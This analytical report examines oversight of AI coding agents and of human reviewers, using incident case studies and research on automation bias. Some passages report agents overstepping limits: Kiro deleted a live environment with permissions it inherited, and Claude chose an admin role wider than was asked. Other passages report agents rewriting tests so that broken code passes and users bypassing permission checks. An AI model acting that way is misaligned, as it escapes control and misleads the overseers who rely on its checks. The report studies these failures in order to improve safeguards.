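Even with bots excluded, the measured rate of human review depends on who counts as a reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source changes written by a person with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else. In GitHub data collected by Agarwal and colleagues, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent; the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. That developer's check counts as independent review only if the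 agent is treated as the author rather than as the developer's tool.

Studies also disagree about the trend over time. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025, but that this share had fallen nearly to the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, human review became less common. Both results can be right, since open-source maintainers may have grown wary of agents while a company under pressure to merge grew more relaxed. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

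*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, by about 8 percentage points. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people may be responsible for it. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell for every type of change, including those with no trace of AI. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the rate would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers wrote the same number of comments on each.

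### What reviewers report

Records can show that a reviewer left no comments, but not whether they read the change or felt able to judge it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed a great deal, and then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on changes. The survey drew 2,590 usable responses, a response rate of 9%. People who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were too busy.

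Of the respondents who could compare reviewing before and after AI-written code, 56% found it harder to handle the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Nearly half (47%) said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. These answers fit the doubled workload and thinner comments that He and colleagues measured, although the companies may have little else in common.

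Many respondents also reported fatigue. Review left 56% feeling more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. In addition, 53% said they had less patience and focus for reviewing. Like the laboratory experiments, the survey can't show whether tired reviewers miss more defects.

Respondents still liked having AI help. Most (78%) said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made them worse. It had made reviewing faster for 68% and slower for 11%. But Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI for review, or used it more often, had less difficulty keeping up. Those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

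AI can shorten each review while total reviewing time still rises. If it cuts the time per review by 30% and the number of reviews doubles, the total goes up by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). The reviewers with the longest queues are also the most likely to try AI, as some of the interviewees had done. And the survey had almost no comparison group, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that buying an AI reviewer will clear a backlog, but it doesn't show that AI review fails to save time.

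The 78% reflects opinions about quality, since nobody counted the defects that these reviewers caught or missed. Of the same reviewers, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Even without AI, the professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation overestimated how many faults they had found.

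The survey also suggests that comment counts can overstate human review. Among respondents who described how they used AI for review, 23% had it post comments automatically and 13% posted its comments by hand without editing them. If such comments appear under a developer's own account, a researcher who excludes every bot account will still count them as human review.

Interviews and survey answers sometimes conflicted. Interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments and repeated the same mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become slightly less common. Most interviewees were among those who did the most reviewing, and many worked in older code that AI handles badly. A company that listened only to its busiest reviewers might overestimate how common these problems are, though those reviewers may also be the ones whose attention it most needs to protect.

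Public debate is an even less direct measure, because the number of posts about a problem doesn't show how often it occurs. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from such posts after a language model had labelled the claims in them, using one neutral reading, one critical of AI review and one favourable to it. Their main claim is that AI by itself makes review neither better nor worse, and that the outcome depends on a team's expertise and how it organises the work. This could explain why the records disagree so often, but it is hard to refute unless somebody first specifies which teams should do well.

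Developers have fairly clear preferences about what to change. Of 14 measures that didn't depend on an AI reviewer, expecting authors to check their own changes before asking for a review was most often ranked among respondents' two most helpful. More information about the author's intent came a close second. Newman and colleagues note that these rankings show how helpful the measures seemed, not whether they worked. Checking first also requires authors to understand what they submit, and 49% of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said this happened less often. At the online shop, an engineer who can't explain the agent's refund fix could run an AI reviewer over it and pass along a clean result, but the payment lead would still have to work out whether the fix was right.

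## Exceptions, bypassed checks and the incidents that followed

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it has in effect made an exception, but the log records an ordinary approval. Exceptions to automated gates are easier to count because someone has to write a rule, change a setting or press a button to bypass the gate.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

Claude Code users can avoid permission prompts by writing an allow-rule, a standing instruction to run any command that matches a pattern. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. The share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

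Some rules allow only a single command, such as one that runs a test, while others allow almost everything. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, a program that runs whatever code it receives. An engineer at the online shop might allow Python so that the agent can run the refund tests without asking. The agent could then use Python to delete files or empty a database, because the rule matches only the start of the command.

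Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users had a very broad rule (48% of 49.5%). In both cases, many people had a rule that let almost all commands run without a check.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A single click counts toward that figure, so it is weak evidence of habit. Better evidence is that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines where the agent could do little damage, and a few heavy users may account for many of them. Anthropic published the data to explain why it was replacing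 prompts with auto mode, so it had a reason to choose figures that made prompts look bad.

Bypassing a check matters more when the check is good. Suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions skip the check. By the earlier formula for exceptions, a user who misses 86% of dangerous commands would then miss about 90%, while a classifier that misses 11% would miss about 33%, three times as many. A company that installs a better gate therefore has more to lose from old exceptions still in place.

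Auto mode deals with part of this problem by ignoring allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. If so, the setting that looked stricter had left Gusto less safe than a gate that interrupts people less often would have.

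### Silenced warnings and administrators' merges

Programmers can usually silence a static analysis warning by adding a comment beside the line or listing the warning in a settings file. This is a sensible way to deal with a false alarm, but the exception can outlast the reason for it. Suppose an engineer at the shop uses a comment to silence a warning about a database query because the query contains only fixed text. A year later, a coding agent adds a customer's search term to the query. An attacker can now tamper with the query, but the tool reports nothing because the comment is still there.

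Someone making a change can also add the comment as part of that change, and so grant an exception for their own work. A coding agent could do the same if its instructions are only to make the checks pass, much as Osmani's agents rewrote tests to match broken behaviour. A team can guard against this by requiring a code owner to approve any change that silences a warning. Some tools can list the comments that no longer silence anything, so engineers can delete them before they hide a new problem.

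The number of warnings a project has silenced doesn't show how many defects got through. Engineers may have silenced 500 warnings because the tool was often wrong, or because they were careless about warnings that were right. Somebody would have to examine a sample to find out which warnings were right.

GitHub exempts administrators from its merge rules by default, so they may not need to silence a failing check. In a small company, the administrators are often the senior engineers who write the most urgent and far-reaching changes. Emergencies produce rushed code whether or not anyone skips a check, so comparing revert rates between merges that skipped checks and those that didn't would not show the harm done by skipping them. It would be fairer to run the skipped checks afterwards, have engineers examine each failure and count the real defects.

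### An agent with too many permissions

An exception can also exist without anyone deciding to make it. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* attributes the interruption to changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the tool ran.

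Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption was brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption.

In the Financial Times' original report on the outage, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon explained that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a second-hand account, adds that significant changes normally need approval from several people. Kiro had inherited the engineer's permissions, so it could act without that approval.

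Both explanations can be true, because the role allowed the agent to delete the environment and the agent chose to do so. An engineer with the same role might not have considered deleting the whole environment, but a rule that no one could delete a live environment alone would have stopped either of them. It is unclear from these accounts whether Kiro requested the engineer's approval before it acted. If it did, the outage is also an example of someone approving a dangerous command.

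Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. If this works as described, a reviewer can catch an overly broad role before an agent inherits it. But the reviewer must know what the role allows, which can be hard to tell from its name.

An automated check can work at the same point. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. This is a single success chosen by the classifier's maker, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would miss such a mismatch. It does show why permissions are worth checking when somebody grants them, because an overly broad role may later make an agent's attempt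 to delete something look authorised.

### Three accounts of Amazon's March outages

For nearly six hours on 5 March 2026, customers on Amazon's shopping site could not complete purchases or see prices and account details. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents on the site in one week.

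The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for a meeting of engineers on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. It didn't specify which incidents the engineers would discuss. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and somebody had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

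Amazon says that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the underlying cause unrelated to AI, because its systems let one team's mistake have a wider effect than it should have. It also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

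The note and the statement don't necessarily contradict each other. The note concerned a pattern over several months, while Amazon's statement concerns incidents within about a week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". An engineer who asks a chatbot how to make a change and then types it by hand has had AI assistance, but a search of the code for AI authorship would find nothing. The sentence could have been removed from the draft because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, so the deletion doesn't show whether it was true.

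The third account, from press reports, is that the change behind the 5 March outage skipped Amazon's formal procedure for approving changes. If that's correct, the outage is little evidence of how well approvers detect defects, because they had no chance to catch this one. Amazon doesn't say which outage involved the wiki, so the bad advice and the skipped approval could belong to the same incident.

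### What senior sign-off would have stopped

The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice-president responsible for the site's technology, had written in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. This reported rule is the best-known response, but Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that these engineers did not need such sign-off. Its public statement also denies any new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

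NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most critical systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. This rule would fit Amazon's denial, since it applies to those systems whether or not the engineer used AI. It would also fit Treadwell's promise of "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the site. Roytburg attributes that phrase to documents seen by CNBC.

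A 90-day reset announced in March would have ended in June, and there seems to be no public report on whether Amazon kept any of the reset's rules. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains a memo, published in October, on a new guideline for the company's engineers. The memo favours judging engineers by long-term outcomes and warns that counting code changes and reviews can do harm if the counts become targets. The warning also applies to sign-off rules, since a senior engineer can meet a target for completed reviews by approving everything quickly.

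The sign-off rule is still a useful example, because companies with similar problems are likely to consider it. The table applies it to the reported failures:

| Failure | Would senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes have stopped it? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro deleted a live environment in December | Only if the rule covered commands as well as code, and the engineer was not senior | Narrower permissions |
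| An engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool | Perhaps, if the engineer mentioned the advice and the senior colleague knew the wiki was outdated | A limit on how far one mistake can spread |
| The 5 March change reportedly skipped approval | No, if people could skip the new approval as well | Software that refuses to deploy unapproved changes |

The incident involving bad advice is the strongest argument for human sign-off. A general automated check can't detect that a wiki page is out of date, whereas a senior engineer who has worked on the system for years might notice at once. But the engineer would have to ask where the idea came from, because the change itself might look reasonable.

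The rule also depends on people reporting their use of AI. A junior engineer in a hurry would have a reason not to mention it, and the company would find it hard to check. If almost every change involves some AI help, the label no longer separates risky changes from safe ones, and the rule in effect requires approval for all junior engineers' work.

Sign-offs could take up much of a senior engineer's day. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer wrote 44.3 changes a month, and the median change was 61 lines long. A senior engineer who signed off for five such developers would have about 221 changes a month, or ten to eleven each working day, which comes to roughly 640 lines a day. At the pace of the NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation professionals, about 80 lines an hour, reading them would take about eight hours, a full working day. The estimate is crude because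 it treats the median length as an average and assumes that old reading speeds still apply. Even at three times that speed, the engineer would spend more than two and a half hours a day on sign-offs and would be under strong pressure to approve changes without reading them.

Amazon could reduce that load by requiring sign-off only for changes that could take down checkout or other critical functions, whoever wrote them. The reported reset is closer to this design. It would have covered mistakes by senior engineers as well as junior ones, and nobody would have had to decide whether a conversation with a chatbot counted as AI assistance.

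### An automated validator that approved a faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The update was a data file of patterns that the installed software used to recognise attacks, and it contained no new program code.

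CrowdStrike explained the failure in a root-cause report that August. The definition for this type of pattern had 21 fields, but the installed program supplied a list of only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier updates had used a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the last field, so the program never needed a 21st value. One of the patterns sent on 19 July had a specific condition there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

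An automated validator had checked the file before release, but it also assumed that the program would supply 21 values, so it passed the file. The validator applied its rule correctly, but the rule didn't match the actual program. The agent's own refund tests had the same weakness.

Loading the update onto one ordinary Windows machine would probably have exposed the fault at once, because that test doesn't depend on a description of the program. Running the validator twice, or adding another one built from the same definition, would not have helped. A human reviewer might also have missed the fault, because the file matched its definition and the reviewer would have had to compare it with code elsewhere to discover the missing value.

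The company had also relied on its record of testing this type of pattern earlier in the year and releasing several updates of the same type without trouble. Those successes were weak evidence about the July update because neither the test nor the earlier updates had used the last field. Meta takes a similar risk when it trusts a runbook that has gone 60 days without an incident. Before relying on a good record, someone has to check that the next change resembles the earlier ones.

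A staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the defect beforehand. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent these data files to everyone at once. The faulty file was available for 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines and checked that they still worked before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That would still have been a serious incident, particularly if the first 1% included a hospital, so a company should start with its own machines.

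Withdrawing the file did little for machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike could release a corrected file within hours, but many of these machines crashed again each time they started. They had to be repaired by hand, and customers had to do much of that work themselves. Lopopolo's argument for quick corrections leaves out this kind of harm, of which this is an extreme case.

Staging has a drawback, because a security company that waits a day to send out a new pattern gives attackers another day. But a fault that crashes machines immediately shows up sooner, and watching a small group for even half an hour might have been enough in this case. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for these files and gave customers more control over when they receive them. It also improved the validator and changed the program to check the length of the list before reading it, which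 lets the program reject a faulty file that passed every earlier check.

### A defect that a human reviewer approved

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free encryption software that a large share of the world's websites used. A contributor wrote the faulty code, and one of the project's core developers reviewed it and added it to the shared code at the end of 2011. The project released it in March 2012, and researchers revealed the flaw more than two years later, in April 2014.

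The code handled "heartbeat" messages, which computers exchange to keep a connection open. One computer sends a piece of text and states its length, and the other sends the text back. The OpenSSL code didn't check that the stated length matched the text. An attacker could send one character, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive that character followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords and the keys that protected the site's traffic.

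The contributor later said he had forgotten to check the length and that the reviewer apparently hadn't noticed either. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 79% of reviewers missed a similar unchecked quantity. Widely used static analysis tools of the time didn't flag the flaw either, so an automated gate might not have stopped it. A test that sent a heartbeat with a false length probably would have caught it.

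Heartbleed and the CrowdStrike failure both happened because a program read beyond the data it had. An automated validator had approved CrowdStrike's update, and a human reviewer had approved the OpenSSL change. The consequences differed because CrowdStrike's program crashed, while OpenSSL kept running and returned the wrong data. A staged release would probably not have stopped Heartbleed, because the first servers to receive the new version would have worked normally, and nobody watching for errors would have had a reason to halt the rollout.

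### Four ways to allow an exception

A company could forbid overrides entirely. Auto mode has such a rule, which Anthropic calls a "hard deny", for sending code or secrets outside the user's organisation. The classifier is designed never to approve this, even if the user asks for it, and administrators can apply the rule to other actions. Users can still choose to do it by switching out of auto mode or running the command themselves.

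An absolute block suits actions that do lasting harm and are almost never legitimate. It suits ordinary code review poorly, because the gate will sometimes stop an urgent repair. Anthropic doesn't give separate error rates for its hard denies, so their benefit is uncertain. A medical trial of near-absolute blocks on certain prescriptions tested the approach more directly.

Another option is to require a second person to approve the override. This makes it harder for engineers to get their own mistakes past the gate, and it gives the company someone to question afterwards. But a second person who approves every request keeps no defects out and makes each exception look better examined than it was. Suppose a gate correctly blocks 20 defective changes in a month, and engineers ask to override eight of those blocks because they believe the gate is wrong. An approver who refuses half of these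 requests keeps out four defective changes that would get through if all eight were approved.

Amazon's peer review for production access and the two reviews in its reported reset rely on a second person, but the company hasn't published failure rates from before and after these measures. Testers in the Claude Code experiment approved most dangerous commands, which is a reason for caution about human approval, though override requests should be much rarer than permission prompts.

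Asking for a logged reason takes less effort and lets an engineer proceed immediately. During Meta's code freeze in July 2023, engineers used pre-approved reasons to merge about a third of the changes that the risk model had held back. Requiring a reason didn't stop people from making exceptions, though many may have been justified. Engineers in Meta's randomised trial abandoned more changes when they had to give a reason for merging past a warning, but they also got an extra reviewer, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

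A log is useful only if someone reads it. If engineers at the shop write "false alarm" 40 times in a month, the payment lead should check a sample of those entries and either repair the gate or refuse more requests. Otherwise, engineers who fill in the form may learn only which reasons get them past the gate.

An exception can also expire. The shop's engineer might allow the agent to use Python until the end of the day, after which Claude Code would prompt for permission again. Expiry is especially useful for permission rules and silenced warnings, which otherwise stay in place until somebody remembers to remove them. It doesn't help with a one-off merge, because the merged code remains after the permission ends.

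The evidence for expiry is even weaker. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules when the user changes mode, not after a set time, and Anthropic doesn't report the effect of this feature separately. In Amazon's reset, the extra checks were due to expire after 90 days, rather than the exceptions. Expiry could also add to fatigue if people have to keep renewing the same sensible exception. A company could test expiry by giving half its teams exceptions that expire after a week and counting both the defects that get through and the renewals people approve without reading.

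The shop can combine these designs. For refund code, it could require a second person to approve an override, record the reason and end the permission after an hour. For a spelling correction, a logged reason is enough. For a command that deletes the payment database, the shop might forbid any override by an agent.

### Why incidents don't give error rates

The Amazon, CrowdStrike and Heartbleed incidents each show that a particular kind of failure can happen, but not how often it happens, because the defects that a check stops rarely make the news. CrowdStrike's validator may have rejected hundreds of faulty files before July 2024, and the reviewer who approved Heartbleed may have caught many other flaws. Those catches wouldn't change the damage, but they would matter in deciding whether to keep the check.

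The published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Large outages get more coverage than small ones, and outages involving AI get more than those involving typing errors. Companies choose what to disclose, and Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about whether AI had caused the outages. Undiscovered defects don't appear in any report, and Heartbleed went undiscovered for two years.

Even a complete list of incidents needs to be read alongside the total number of changes, just as the flagged Claude Code sessions needed totals. If AI-assisted changes caused four of a company's five incidents but made up 900 of its 1,000 changes, their incident rate would be 0.44%, compared with 1% for the other changes.

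## Human and automated oversight of AI outside code changes

Researchers can rarely calculate error rates from software incidents, but they have run many experiments with doctors and security screeners in which they knew the right answer to every case. These experiments help show whether people supervise a machine that reads X-rays or suggests a diagnosis any better than they check an agent's code.

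### Bad advice from a machine

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors who use decision software. People show this bias when they follow an automated system's wrong recommendation or when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

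| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the table compares good advice with bad advice, and part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing a helpful hint. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, bad advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and good advice raised it by about 20.

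The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study that measured participants' accuracy before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, it improves accuracy overall when:

13.4*q* > 4.8(1 − *q*)

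That is true for any *q* above about 26%, so even a poor AI would have helped these participants on average. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, so their break-even point was about 42%.

But an average can hide the errors that matter most. The students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, while their accuracy on images that showed disease or injury fell by 3.4 points. Similarly, a company that tracked only how often its reviewers were right could conclude that an AI reviewer was helping while more defects got through.

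Answering before seeing the AI's answer may have protected the radiography participants. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but a company could easily try the same order in code review by hiding the AI reviewer's comments until the human reviewer has written some.

Doctors also follow bad advice from language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to get suggestions without errors and others to get suggestions with clinically significant errors deliberately added. Those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference in scores probably understates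 the effect on those who did.

Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI went on making its mistakes after it stopped giving recommendations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a later experiment in which participants classified tissue samples. The AI gave wrong recommendations on ten samples of one kind, and participants then classified five more of that kind without it. Warning participants that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to repeat its mistakes on those five. If a company returns to human review whenever its AI reviewer is unavailable, the human reviewers may have learned to miss the same problems as the AI.

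### When a person and an AI do better together

A person overseeing an AI may correct more of its mistakes than they adopt, so automation bias alone is not enough reason to remove them. To find out whether the person helps, researchers have to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that made all three measurements and were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

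They compared results from different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Hedges' *g* also corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The pair did better than both when the person was stronger than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

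One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a payment engineer who knows the refund system should be free to disagree with an AI reviewer, while a colleague who has never seen the code might do better to accept its verdict.

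The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better of the two on decisions (*g* = −0.27), where people choose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers do when deciding whether to approve a code change. They did slightly better on creating things such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

These systems were mostly older than today's language models, but the same researchers have published an update on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies:

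| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes (separate comparisons) | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the row above | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the newer experiments didn't test the AI alone. The two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the update doesn't show that pairs have become worse. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They warn that an agent's early mistakes could affect every later step.

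Both analyses compare the human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone, as measured afterwards. A company has to choose between a person and an AI in advance and may choose wrongly. The better performer is also sometimes just the luckier one, which makes the pair look slightly worse than it is.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, like a reviewer who may overrule a gate. If a change has to pass both checks, the reviewer can't undo a correct block. The results therefore support limiting overrides when the gate is more accurate than the reviewer, but they are weaker evidence against requiring two approvals.

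Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having both judge everything. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task by a fixed rule, too few for a clear result. In the update, pairs that divided the work did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The hypothesis fits the design in which software merges routine changes and people read the risky ones.

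### Why people miss what they seldom see

People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare, even if it is equally visible. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew wide attention to it in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

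Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't remove the problem, as the paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These are among the worst reported results, and rarity is probably not the only cause.

One explanation is that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times start to answer out of habit, faster and sometimes before they have finished looking. Approving permission prompts is similarly repetitive. If one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous and an engineer approves 50 a day, the engineer will see a dangerous one about once in 200 working days, and nearly every approval in between will have been correct. The 1,053 testers who judged Claude Code's commands encountered danger far more often,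 since each saw a dangerous command within a single session.

These miss rates can't be applied to software, because reading a command is different from searching a picture. A command may look alarming in a way that a knife in a crowded suitcase does not. But the same tendency could affect reviewers who rarely see a defect.

Automated checks can make this problem better or worse for reviewers. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 changes were defective, or 5%. A gate placed before the reviewer removes 25 of the defective changes and about 48 sound ones, so only 2.7% of the changes the reviewer reads are defective. A router that sends the reviewer 90% of defective changes and 30% of sound ones raises that share to 13.6%. If reviewers miss more defects when defects are rarer, the gate will add less protection than one would expect from its own miss rate, and the router may help reviewers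 catch a larger share of the defects they read.

The effect is hard to counter. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms. The breast-screening study found that planting extra targets did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieve.

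A company could plant defective changes in the review queue to measure how often reviewers miss them, even if the practice doesn't make reviewers more alert. It would need to remove the planted changes reliably before release, and its engineers would have to accept spending some time on changes that won't be released.

### The cost of a block that is hard to override

Hospitals have had a similar problem with exceptions. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but doctors often override the warnings. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested whether a nearly absolute block would work better. Their randomised trial covered 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia between August 2006 and February 2007.

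The block applied to warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. One group of clinicians met the block when they ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other. The control group followed the hospitals' usual practice. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes:

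| | Alerts | Desired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly absolute block | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |

The block changed prescribing far more than usual practice did, but clinicians still reordered the drug after about 43% of the alerts. Some of these reorders may have been right, but the measure counts every reorder as a failure, even when the patient needed both drugs.

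The trial ended early because the block delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine, the health system involved, says that its review board stopped the trial after six months and that none of the four came to harm. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

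Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, though with so few delays the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. If clinicians in the block group had responded at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. They dropped 111, so the block prevented roughly 85 more orders, or about 21 for each delay. That ratio doesn't show whether the block was worth having, because many patients who take both drugs suffer no bleeding, and a delayed antibiotic can be fatal in a serious infection.

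This is the closest experimental evidence on the drawbacks of gates that are hard to override, although it concerns a fixed rule about drugs, not AI. A software company that forbids overrides should expect more compliance with its blocks, but also delays to some urgent repairs. Counting overrides would not reveal those delays. Strom and colleagues found the four delays in their study because they monitored what happened to patients. A company would similarly need to track how long each legitimate change that was blocked took to reach customers.

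### Whether the law can require good supervision

Governments often respond to the risks of an algorithm by requiring a person to supervise it. Ben Green argues against relying on such supervision in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He finds that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases and make up for its inflexibility.

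Green's second objection is that when lawmakers require oversight anyway, they create "a false sense of security", so agencies adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. The requirement also lets agencies and vendors shift blame. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the office and the vendor can blame the official who approved the refusal, even though that official had little chance of noticing the error. An overloaded engineer who approves a change without reading it is in much the same position. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit that justification for public review.

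In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, said that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

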